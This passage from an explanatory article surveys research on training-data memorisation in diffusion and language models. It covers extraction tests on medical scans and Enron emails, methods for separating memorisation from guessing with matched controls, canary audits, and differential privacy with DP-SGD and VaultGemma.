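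On average, the models had memorised 37.2 per cent of the training scans, and 68.7 per cent of the synthetic scans were copies. Some of these matches are accidental, since a large pool of generated scans is likely to contain one that resembles any given patient's. When Dar and colleagues ran the test on scans that the model had not been trained on, the test wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of the brain scans and 5.9 per cent of the X-rays. It flagged 25 to 31 per cent of the brain scans and 33 per cent of the X-rays used in training, so chance explains only a small part of the result. The models produced these copies without any attacker involved, so a hospital that published the synthetic scans would have published the copies too.

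These rates apply to models trained for a long time on small datasets. When the researchers increased the number of X-rays from 5,000 to 20,000, the memorised share fell from over half to 17.7 per cent, but the number of memorised X-rays rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the X-rays during training worked better, cutting the memorised share from 32.6 to 5.6 per cent, although it blurred some fine detail in the generated X-rays.

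In Dar and colleagues' tests on three-dimensional scans, a model that generates a compressed scan piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, memorised 40 to 58 per cent of the training scans. On all three datasets, it memorised more than the diffusion models did. These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that diffusion models memorise more than other generators.

### Language models that fill in gaps

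An attacker who already has part of an image can ask a diffusion model for the rest. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and had models fill it in. The results were much closer to the original when the model had been trained on the picture.

Diffusion language models work in a similar way. They start with a text in which some or all tokens are masked and restore them over several steps, in any order, using the words on both sides. The usual extraction test supplies the opening of a training text and checks the continuation, which is only one way to query such a model. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the tester mask any set of tokens. A text counts as extractable if the model has at least a chosen probability, such as 50 per cent, of restoring every masked token exactly in at least one of n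 tries. The chance of success in one try is still a product of token probabilities, but each depends on the text visible at that step. Because the order can vary between tries, the tester averages this chance over many orders.

The number of steps matters because the model draws tokens restored in the same step independently of one another. Suppose a phone number ends in 47, and the model gives 47 and 82 a probability of one half each as the last two digits. If it draws both digits at once, each is correct half the time, so it produces 47 only a quarter of the time and may also produce 42 or 87. If it draws the first digit before the second, it draws a 4 half the time and always follows it with a 7, so it produces 47 half the time. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed order, dividing the restoration into smaller steps never lowers the chance of exact recovery, provided that more correct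 text never makes the model's predictions worse.

Researchers fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion language model, on the Enron emails and tested whether it would leak email addresses. With 3,000 prompts and up to 10,000 tries for each, 9 addresses had at least a 50% chance of being recovered when the model filled in the missing text in one step. When it restored one token at a time, 179 addresses did.

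*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, by Wang and Asokan, also reports that recovery increases with more steps, and when the model fixes its most confident tokens first instead of choosing positions at random. Changing the temperature made little difference below 1. A company's model will therefore leak less if it uses few steps to save time, but anyone who has the weights can choose the slower settings.

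The position of the gap had an even larger effect. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on 10,000 Enron messages and showed it part of each test passage. The model restored 2.0 per cent of the hidden email addresses when the visible text came at the beginning and 6.3 per cent when the same amount was split between the two ends. When they hid only the address, it restored 40.5 per cent, and the figure for phone numbers was 28.9 per cent.

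This last test is realistic. If a court orders a company to release its emails with the personal details blacked out, someone with access to a model trained on the originals could use it to fill in the blanks. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA-8B restored only 1.4 per cent of the email addresses and 0.3 per cent of the phone numbers, so it learnt nearly all of the details it restored afterwards, or how to guess them, from the 10,000 messages. As in the other Enron tests, some of the email addresses may be correct guesses, and testing on messages left out of the fine-tuning would have shown how many.

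A model can also reveal a prompt when given the response. After Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on pairs of prompts and responses, it could reconstruct 3.4 per cent of the prompts exactly from the responses alone. A user who publishes a chatbot's answer may therefore reveal the private question that prompted it.

The two studies differ on whether diffusion language models are safer than ordinary ones. Luo and colleagues made the closer comparison. They trained an ordinary model and a diffusion model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data, then fine-tuned both on the Enron emails. Given only the text before an email address, the ordinary model leaked 213 addresses and the diffusion model 16. Wang and Asokan compared larger models that differed in their original training, but they also let the attacker use the text after the address. The table shows the percentage of email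 addresses recovered.

| What the attacker does | LLaMA-2-7B (ordinary) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues from the text before the address | 35.9 | 16.3 | 2.9 |
| Samples 16 continuations and picks the one that best fits the text after it | 49.9 | 23.4 | 4.7 |
| Fills the gap directly | Not tested | 40.5 | 10.8 |

As Wang and Asokan argue, testing a diffusion model with only the preceding text underestimates its risk. But the ordinary model still leaked the most addresses when the attacker used the text on both sides.

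### Why counts of copied images disagree

Tests for leaked email addresses can count exact matches, because an address is either correct or not. A generated image almost never matches the original in every pixel, and researchers have not agreed how close it must be to count as a copy. *SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reproducing a whole picture almost exactly from reproducing a particular person or object in a new picture, and notes that neither has a precise mathematical definition.

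A fixed limit on pixel distance can overcount copies. In CIFAR-10, even a strict limit of 0.05 mostly matched plain blue skies and green landscapes with one another. Nasr and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the average distance to the 50 closest training pictures, so a match counted only if it was unusually close. When Kriplani and colleagues applied this correction to 5,000 generated pictures, most of the strongest matches were still blurry pictures of nearly a single colour. Their sample is too small to show how many of the 1,280 reported copies are false.

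Pixel distance can also miss copies. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes generated images that reproduce most of a training picture but change part of it. A program can recognise these only if it finds the right original and ignores the part that varies. Webster found such copies even in newer systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. The count of 107 for Stable Diffusion is therefore probably too low, even for the prompts that researchers tried.

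Many researchers instead use SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images, but their similarity thresholds vary. *Finding DoRI* (2025) counts an image as a copy if its similarity is above 0.7. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) cites 0.6 as the usual threshold for varied photographs, but raises it to 0.85 because all embryo images look alike.

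Two radiologists also disagreed when Dar and colleagues showed them 25 brain scans that the researchers' program had classified as copies. One found no exact copies and the other found 12, although both accepted most of the rest as copies with small anatomical differences.

*Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition for brain scans. Every anatomical structure in an exact duplicate must match the real scan, and the only differences allowed are flaws such as uniform blur. Three experts applied this definition to 8,780 pairs of real and generated scans and agreed almost perfectly, perhaps partly because half the pairs were random and easy to judge. The table shows the share of exact duplicates each detection method found, first with the scans aligned and then after random flips, small rotations and changes in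 contrast.

| Method | Aligned scans | Altered scans |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 84% | 2% |
| SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity | 78% | 0% |
| SSCD | 50% | 3% |
| Dar and colleagues' method, retrained | 2% | 1% |
| Scardace and colleagues' method | 69% | 58% |

The last method has an advantage because Scardace and colleagues designed it for this kind of scan. The poor result for Dar and colleagues' method is harder to interpret because, in their own tests, it found between 81 and 100 per cent of the copies that a person had identified. It may have adapted badly to the new data, or the two groups may have been counting different things. Either way, changing the method can reduce a high count to nearly zero, so the 37.2 per cent for medical scans and the 2.5 per cent for CIFAR-10 can't be used to rank the models.

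Kriplani and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a grey border of random brightness, which they can measure exactly, to each training picture. They later ask the model to restore the border. The shade serves the same purpose as the random digits of a text canary. The method works less well for heavily duplicated pictures, and it requires adding the borders before training, so it can't measure what an existing image generator has memorised.

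## Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2: telling memory from a good guess

It's easier to check whether a model has reproduced a sentence or an email address exactly than to judge whether two pictures match. But an exact match doesn't prove memorisation, because the text may have been easy to predict. Some of the addresses that models produced in the Enron tests, for example, may have been correct guesses. To tell memorisation from guessing, Cooper and colleagues run the same extraction on comparable text from outside the training data and check how often it succeeds.

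### Two complaints about extraction

Some critics say that extraction studies count guesses as memorised text. Short endings are often easy to guess. Any decent language model continues "the United States of" with "America", whichever pages it was trained on. Cooper and colleagues criticise a 2026 study of copyrighted books for counting every run of five consecutive words as a match, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens.

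The prompt can also reveal the answer. One method from 2024 searches for a string of odd words that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter. With a slightly relaxed rule for success, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, produce a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ends. That prompt contained several words of the remark. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but success with this method doesn't show that it did.

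The opposite complaint is that extraction proves little, because models can complete text missing from their training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and gave them the first 25 tokens of every training document. Whenever a model produced the next 25 tokens exactly, they deleted all exact copies of that 50-token passage from the training data. New models trained from scratch on the remaining data still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted passages.

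Much of this happened because the training data still held near-copies and shorter pieces of the deleted passages. When Liu and colleagues used stronger filters that also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1 per cent. Some passages were also predictable, such as sequences of numbers that the model could continue by counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the removal test on a smaller OLMo 2 model and found that many of the texts the model completed were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to circulate in slightly different versions.

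Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy is training data too, so a model that completes the passage is still drawing on memory. The fall from 40 to 1 per cent supports them, and Liu and colleagues themselves describe many of the leftover passages as "de facto members" of the training set. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what counts as being in the training data. This matters for privacy because a company that deletes a customer's letter from its training data may still train on a forwarded copy with a different header.

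Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models to complete six chosen texts, using data that contained no long stretch of any of them. One method used many short fragments of the chosen text. Such a dataset is unlikely to arise by accident, since whoever builds it needs to have the whole text.

### Matched controls and the threshold

A tester who wants to rule out guessing first collects matched controls. These should resemble the strings under test in source, format and length, but come from outside the training data. The tester then gives each string a score, such as the probability that the model generates it, using the same model, kind of prompt and decoding rule for both groups. For a string s and N controls, the p-value is

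p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If there are 99 controls and two of them score at least as high as s, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. If s were another text from outside the training data, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come in the top three 3 per cent of the time. A tester would therefore conclude that the model has memorised s if they accept a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, but not if they accept only 1 per cent.

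Equivalently, with 99 controls and a limit of 5 per cent, s must score higher than the fifth-highest control. The lowest possible p-value with 99 controls is 0.01, so a limit below 1 per cent requires more controls.

A prompt that makes every string easier to produce also raises the controls' scores, and therefore the threshold, so the tester doesn't need a special rule against misleading prompts. For the same reason, repeated phrases such as "I love you", which the GPT-2 researchers had to filter out by comparison with zlib, should cause no trouble.

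The false-positive rate applies to each string separately, so anyone who tests thousands of strings should expect some false alarms. With 5,000 controls and the simplest correction for repeated testing, a tester can check at most 250 strings while keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent.

### Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model with public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data end, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

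| Length of ending | Training passages completed (of 5,000) | Controls completed (of 5,000) | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 377 (7.54%) | 91 | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 37 (0.74%) | 1 | 0.04% |

The floor is the expected rate at which the test flags text from outside the training data. Its calculation, like the p-value's, adds one to both counts, which gives 92/5,001 for the shorter endings.

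For 10-token endings, the floor is about 24 per cent of the 7.54 per cent rate for training passages, so predictability can account for that share of the completions. A researcher who tested only training passages would have reported them all as memorised. The comparison can't show which of the 377 completions were guesses. For 50-token endings, the model completed a tenth as many training passages, but hardly any of those can be guesses. The single control it completed contained text from before 2024, so it should not have been a control.

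Very short endings are nearly useless as evidence of memorisation. When the ending was a single token, the model got it right for 65 per cent of the training passages and 58 per cent of the controls.

Greedy decoding shows only whether the model reproduces an ending, so Cooper and colleagues also calculated the probability of each ending under sampling. They allowed a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, which put the threshold at the fifth-highest probability among the controls. For 10-token endings the threshold was 0.95, so an ending counted only if the model was almost certain to produce it. For 50-token endings it was only 0.0000089. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they found evidence of memorisation in 1.06 per cent of training passages with the shorter endings and 2.64 per cent with the longer ones. The longer endings revealed more memorisation because the added length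 makes an ending even harder to guess than to reproduce from memory.

The result depends on the quality of the controls. New Wikipedia entries can reuse old text, and an exhaustive check found such text in 12 of the 5,000 controls. Ten of these were at the top of the ranking, where they raised the threshold and so hid some memorisation. Removing all 12 increased the estimate for 50-token endings at the strictest setting from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent. Poorly matched controls can instead make the estimate too high. If the 2024 entries had covered less predictable subjects, the threshold would have been too low and some guesses would have been counted as memorisation.

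Controls also make it fairer to compare models of different sizes, because larger models are better at both guessing and memorising. In a version of the test that used unrestricted sampling and excluded the contaminated controls, the rate for 50-token endings was 2.7 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 3.7 per cent for both the 13-billion and 32-billion models.

### How many tries extraction takes

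A probability of 0.0000089 can be good evidence that a model has memorised a passage, but a user would almost never see that passage in ordinary output. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose two conditions for extractable memorisation. The string's score must exceed the threshold set by the controls, and a fixed procedure must produce the string with near certainty within a realistic number of tries.

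The number of tries follows from the formula for at least one success in n tries, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the desired chance of success, c, and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For a 95 per cent chance and a small p, the number of tries is roughly 3/p. A string with a probability of 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 tries, or five minutes at a thousand tries a second. At the same rate, a string with a probability of 10⁻²¹ takes about 3 × 10²¹ tries, or about 95 billion years.

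Cooper and colleagues use 100,000 tries as an example of a realistic limit. A string with a probability of 10⁻⁵ falls outside this limit because it has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing within that many tries. When they tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, with a 2025 novel by the same author as the control, they found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the book, but only 12.3 per cent was extractable within 100,000 tries.

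Which extractions are realistic depends on the attacker's method. A form of beam search that takes about as much computation as 20 samples recovered some passages of the novel that sampling would not be expected to produce in 100,000 tries. The tree search used on the Enron mailboxes doesn't depend on sampling either, so a developer who publishes a model's weights can't treat a memorised number as safe just because sampling would rarely produce it.

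### Random numbers and guessable addresses

The Wikipedia results show that short strings can be weak evidence of memorisation, because short pieces of ordinary text are easy to predict. A random nine-digit number is also only a few tokens long, but it can still be strong evidence because its digits are hard to guess. A model that has not memorised the number gives it an average probability of one in 10⁹, whatever the prompt. A probability of one in a thousand would be a million times that baseline.

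A canary of this kind has built-in controls, which are the alternative numbers it is ranked against to calculate its exposure. If it outranks 999 randomly chosen alternatives, its p-value is 0.001.

Real identifiers can be easier to guess than random numbers because fixed rules determine some of their digits, as in card numbers. The baseline of one in a billion also applies only to guessing one particular number. If the training data contain a million different nine-digit numbers, a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of matching one of them. A tester who generates 100,000 numbers should then expect about 100 matches by luck.

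We don't know how often a model would guess an email address built from a name without having seen it, because that depends on how common the name is, which provider the person uses and whether their employer follows a fixed pattern. Genuine addresses of similar people who don't appear in the training data would make better controls than random strings of letters, which no model is likely to produce. The decoy addresses in the reinforcement learning experiment had a similar weakness to random strings.

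In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) train models in pairs, so they don't need to find similar people. Both models learn from the same web text, but one also learns from artificial biographies that include details such as an email address, a birthday and a random identifier. Each biography occurs 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. A tester can ask both models the same question about the same person, and the answers from the model trained without the biographies show how much can be guessed.

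In one of these models, with eight billion parameters, an attacker who already knew most of a biography could recover the missing details with almost 100 per cent accuracy after 16 copies, but accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the name. Wei and colleagues also found that email addresses, occupations and random identifiers follow different patterns, so a model may memorise one fact about a person and not another. The method gives excellent controls, but it requires training a large model twice, and nobody can apply it to a model that has no version trained without the records.

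### Personal details with the cues removed

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* examines how much of the reported leakage of personal details depends on hints in the prompt. The researchers tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. They searched the models' public training data for passages that link a name with an email address and a phone number, then tried to recover the address or number with two kinds of prompt. One was the 100 tokens that came before it in the passage, and the other was a short request with the person's name and sometimes their other contact detail.

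They measured the hint, or cue, in each prompt as

cue = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and answer / length of answer

The calculation ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, the researchers scored the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leaving out endings such as ".com", and averaged the two scores, weighted by length. Suppose the prompt is "The email of Jane Example is" and the person's address is jane.example at Gmail. The prompt contains all 11 letters of "janeexample" and, in the word "email", four of the five letters of "gmail". The cue is 15/16, or 0.94, and a stranger could probably guess the address too.

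Given the preceding text, the largest model recovered 527 email addresses (1.08 per cent) and 118 phone numbers (0.23 per cent). The average cue was 0.90 for the addresses it recovered and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the recovered phone numbers had a near-copy in the prompt, such as a fax number that differed by one or two digits. When the researchers counted only cases with a cue below 0.5, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language.

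When the prompt was a short request with the person's name, the largest model gave 172 correct email addresses across six wordings of the request, a success rate of 0.06 per cent. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and most of them closely followed the person's name. The model also gave 12 correct phone numbers, but in each case the email address in the prompt already contained the digits.

The strongest evidence for guessing comes from a further 16,826 cases whose email addresses do not occur in the training data. When the cues were equally strong, the success rate for these cases was almost the same as for cases from the training data. This comparison gives no sign that memorisation contributed much to the recoveries.

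The researchers conclude that cues explain reported leakage better than memorisation does. This conclusion is convincing for most of what these three models recovered, but there are reasons to doubt that it holds for all models and all personal details.

- A few recoveries had weak cues. With the largest model, they included a Belarusian email address with a cue of 0, an English phone number with a cue of 0.20 and a Swedish one with a cue of 0.33. Unless these are common placeholders, they are hard to explain as guesses.
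- Leaving out strong cues also leaves out some memorised details. If a model has memorised an address that follows its owner's name, this method can't count it.
- When the researchers asked for lists of contact details without naming anyone, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. They consider this negligible because it is less than 0.3 per cent of what the model generated. Without controls, nobody can tell how many of the matches were luck.
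- The evidence is weaker for the Enron emails. In a repeat of earlier work with GPT-J, the average cue was 0.77 for the 333 addresses that the model recovered and 0.55 for those it missed. This gap is smaller than in the multilingual models, and there was no comparison with Enron addresses from outside the training data.

The study also leaves out fine-tuning and more specialised attacks. Larger models may memorise addresses that these multilingual models did not, as the Enron addresses recovered from DeepSeek-V3.1 suggest.

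### When a correct guess does harm

Threatening calls do the same harm whether a model memorised the victim's phone number or guessed it. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), one of the studies whose approach the cue researchers re-examined, recovered at most 68 email addresses when it tested whether models could connect people with their details. It notes that even low-accuracy attacks can be harmful when someone uses them maliciously.

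A model can also infer details that are not stated in the training data. Wei and colleagues trained models on conversations between people with random usernames, each written to reflect a particular personality. Given a description of a personality, their best attack picked the right username from ten options 34 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Each conversation in that test appeared 64 times in the training data. When the attack started from a username and tried to pick the personality, it did little better than chance.

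The right remedy depends on whether the model memorised a detail or guessed it. Deleting a customer's record before training, or training with differential privacy, limits what the model can memorise about that customer. Neither prevents the model from guessing a Gmail address from a name, although a stranger could often make the same guess without it. An organisation that tests its model should count all the correct personal details in the output, since any of them can do harm. It should also run the same test on similar people outside the training data, because only a higher rate of correct details for people in the training data is evidence that the model memorised their records.

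## Smart Compose and VaultGemma: testing and limiting memorisation before release

A company that trains a model on customers' emails needs to find out before release whether the model will show one customer's words to another. Google faced this problem with Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence as someone writes an email. Google trained the model on the personal emails of millions of users, so the suggestions one person receives can draw on what others wrote.

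### The Smart Compose test

The Smart Compose model was an LSTM, like the small network trained on financial news, but it had millions of parameters and predicted whole words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Carlini and colleagues tested it with canaries of five or seven random words, treating the first two and last two words as known and the one or three in the middle as secret. They planted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times, trained the full model on a billion word sequences and measured how far each canary outranked its alternatives.

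Canaries that occurred once in the billion sequences had negligible exposure. Exposure rose with the number of copies but was only 10 at 10,000 copies. In the small model, a number planted once usually ranked first. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to the huge amount of email text. The small model trained repeatedly on only a few megabytes, so its canary made up a far larger share of its training.

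An exposure of 10 means that a canary ranks in the top 1/1,024 of its possible alternatives, so how safe it is depends on the number of alternatives. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, three secret words allow eight trillion phrases, and about eight billion of them would still rank above the canary. With only one secret word, the canary would rank about 20th, although a phrase that occurs 10,000 times is unlikely to be one person's secret.

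Google used the test to check that the model learnt only phrases common to many users. Carlini and colleagues explain that a developer can also use such results to limit how often a unique sequence occurs in the training data and how much text comes from any small group of users. Clipping and noise, described below, can then remove any remaining exposure. The researchers present these safeguards as options and don't give the released model's settings.

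The test can also help a developer choose between training methods. Carlini and colleagues trained many versions of another word-level model on 500 megabytes of Wikipedia, with an eight-word canary inserted five times. The most accurate version memorised the canary well enough that it could be extracted, but other versions were about as accurate and memorised much less.

A negative result covers only the canaries and attacks that the tester tried, so it is not a guarantee. In the same study, a character-level model memorised random numbers more readily than random words, so a negative result for random words is weak evidence that a model has not memorised card numbers.

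### Canaries that read like real emails

In June 2026, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, by researchers at Google, showed how much the choice of canary matters. The researchers asked Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, to write emails that staff at a large American energy company might have sent around 2000, and planted the results among the Enron emails. At a temperature of 0.8, the model wrote plausible messages about matters such as a delayed propane delivery, but at 3 the text broke down into fragments of many languages. Testers can make these canaries without looking at any private email, and can repeat them without making a real person's details easier to extract.

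The researchers recommend planting the canaries in the final model's training data. The older method trains a separate test model with the same settings, which costs more and leaves some doubt about whether the two models memorised equally. The drawback of the recommended method is that the released model also trains on the canaries, and large numbers of the strangest ones made its predictions on unseen emails worse.

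In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on about 466,000 emails in a single pass. An attacker then tried to tell the planted canaries from similar ones left out of the training data. When each planted canary appeared ten times, the attack separated the two groups perfectly at the higher temperatures. Strings of random tokens, an older kind of canary, gave a much weaker signal unless they appeared 30 times, so a tester who relied on them would have underestimated the risk.

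Random tokens were hard for the attack to identify, probably because the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. This gives the model little room to store text unlike its earlier training data. When they trained all the weights of a smaller Gemma 3 model, the attack identified even random tokens as reliably as the test could measure.

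No single temperature worked best for every attack. When the attacker had to complete a canary's last ten tokens from its first 50, the more natural emails, generated at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5, gave the strongest results. The researchers call a clean audit a "necessary but often insufficient" condition for privacy and recommend formal protection as well.

### What differential privacy promises

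Differential privacy limits all possible attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let A be a training program that makes random choices, D and D′ two datasets that differ in at most one record, and S any set of possible results. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D contains a customer's email and D′ is the same dataset without it. S can be any outcome that worries the customer, such as a model that completes "my card number is" with the right digits. Including the email can raise the probability of that outcome to at most e^ε times what it would be without the email, plus δ. The limit also covers anything people later do with the model, including generating text, as long as they don't use the original data again.

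The term δ allows for a small chance of failure. A program that published one randomly chosen record out of n would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet it would expose one person's entire record. Developers therefore need a δ smaller than 1/n. Carlini and colleagues describe ε = 1 with such a δ as a typical strong guarantee.

For example, suppose an attacker has one guess at a random secret that appears in one record. If the secret were a nine-digit number and the training data did not contain it, the chance of guessing it would be one in a billion. The table shows the highest chance that differential privacy allows when the data do contain the secret, before adding δ.

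| ε | Largest improvement (e^ε) | Nine-digit number | Four-digit PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 in a billion | 1 in 3,700 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 7.4 in a billion | 1 in 1,400 |
| 8 | about 3,000 times | 3 in a million | 30 per cent |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may succeed much less often. An ε of 8 still gives useful protection to a nine-digit number but very little to a PIN. δ matters just as much. A δ of one in 100,000 would allow a success rate 10,000 times that of a blind guess at the nine-digit number, whatever the value of ε.

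Repeated copies weaken the limit quickly, because the definition covers a change of one record. Removing all k copies of a secret means removing k records, and each removal can change the probability by a factor of up to e^ε. The total factor can therefore reach e^(kε), and the allowance for δ grows too. With ε = 1, the factor is 2.7 for one copy, about 1,100 for seven and 1.3 billion for 21. That last figure is more than the number of possible nine-digit numbers, so the guarantee no longer limits the attacker.

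### DP-SGD, step by step

DP-SGD is the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy. It changes how the training program calculates each weight update.

1. The program draws a batch by including each training example independently with a small probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example. The gradient is the list of changes to the weights that the example calls for.
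3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 10, a gradient of length 50 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 4 stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total for every weight. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C.
5. It uses the noisy total to update the weights in the usual way.

In symbols, the noisy total is

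g̃ = Σ clip_C(∇ℓ(θ; x)) + N(0, σ²C²I), where clip_C(v) = v / max(1, ‖v‖/C)

The sum runs over the examples x in the batch, and ℓ is the loss. An accounting method calculates ε from q, σ and the number of updates, for a chosen δ. ε falls with more noise and rises with more updates.

A card number in one email can contribute a change of length at most C, and noise of similar size hides it. Thousands of examples of a grammar rule contribute changes in the same direction, so their sum stands out from the noise. The same mechanism also makes rare but harmless facts harder to learn, because it hides a fact that occurs in a single document much as it hides a secret.

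Carlini and colleagues used DP-SGD to train their small LSTM on the financial news, which contained one planted canary, with δ set to one in a billion. The table compares the models trained with the same optimiser.

| ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure | Canary extractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 | No |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 | No |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 | No |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 | No |
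| 200 million | 1.32 | 3.2 | No |
| 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 | No |
| No differential privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 | Yes |

All the private models had an exposure between about 1 and 3, which is hard to tell from chance with a single canary. Carlini and colleagues report that the best private model's test loss was about 10 per cent higher than the non-private model's, although the figures in their table give 8 per cent. That private model had an ε of a billion, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. At an ε of 1.21, which gives a strong guarantee, the loss was 36 per cent higher than the non-private model's. Private training was also 10 to 100 times slower.

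Exposure probably stayed low at enormous values of ε for two reasons. First, ε covers the worst possible attack, while the experiment tried only one. Second, the calculated ε can greatly overstate the privacy loss. Carlini and colleagues note that better proofs have lowered it by orders of magnitude without any change to the training. They conclude that a little carefully chosen clipping and noise can do much to limit memorisation.

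The 2026 audit only partly supports this conclusion. The Google researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with clipping and very little noise (σ of about 0.004), using each canary once. The noise clearly reduced memorisation. But when they trained long enough to match the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, an attacker could still identify more than 75 per cent of some email-like canaries while wrongly flagging 25 per cent of the controls. The attacker could not exceed 75 per cent at that error rate with any of the older kinds of canary, so a tester who used only those would have judged the noise level safe.

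### VaultGemma

These experiments used either a small model or fine-tuning with differential privacy, which protects only the new data. A fine-tuned model may already have memorised personal details during its original training. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained with DP-SGD from the start. At its release it was the largest open-weight model trained this way.

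VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This limits the chance of guessing a nine-digit number from one record in one try to about 7.5 in a billion. A record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one, and does not correspond to a person or a web page.

This definition gives repeated text less protection, because the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Google drew more heavily on its better sources, so a single document could enter the training data up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. For a nine-digit number, seven copies raise the cap from 7.5 in a billion to about 1 in 800, and with 11 copies the guarantee no longer sets a cap. A phone number that appears on many web pages could easily have more copies than that.

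To measure memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples from the training data, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. No continuation matched the original exactly or came within 10 per cent of it. Gemma 3 and every earlier Gemma model in their comparison had memorised a detectable amount. The result is strong evidence that VaultGemma rarely repeats ordinary passages, but weaker evidence about short identifiers or text repeated so often that the formal limit no longer applies.

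The protection required a lot of computing power. Each update used about 518,000 sequences, and training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. Large batches help because the useful signal grows with the number of examples, while the noise added to each weight stays the same.

It also made the model less capable. The first three rows of the table come from Sinha and colleagues. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured factual accuracy in text the models generated. All scores are percentages.

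| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy, texts about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual accuracy, texts about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma did especially badly on trivia, as one would expect if private training suppresses facts that occur in only a few documents. But differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3. VaultGemma used the data and much of the training method of the older Gemma 2, so Gemma 3 had other advantages.

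As of late 2026, nobody seems to have trained a larger model than VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, and the September study of factual accuracy still uses VaultGemma as its example. A company that wants a more capable model can start from an ordinary one and fine-tune it with differential privacy on its own customers' data. This protects the customers but not the people whose details were in the original training data. VaultGemma's guarantee likewise does not cover emails that a company later uses to fine-tune it without differential privacy.

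### Removing duplicates and identifiers

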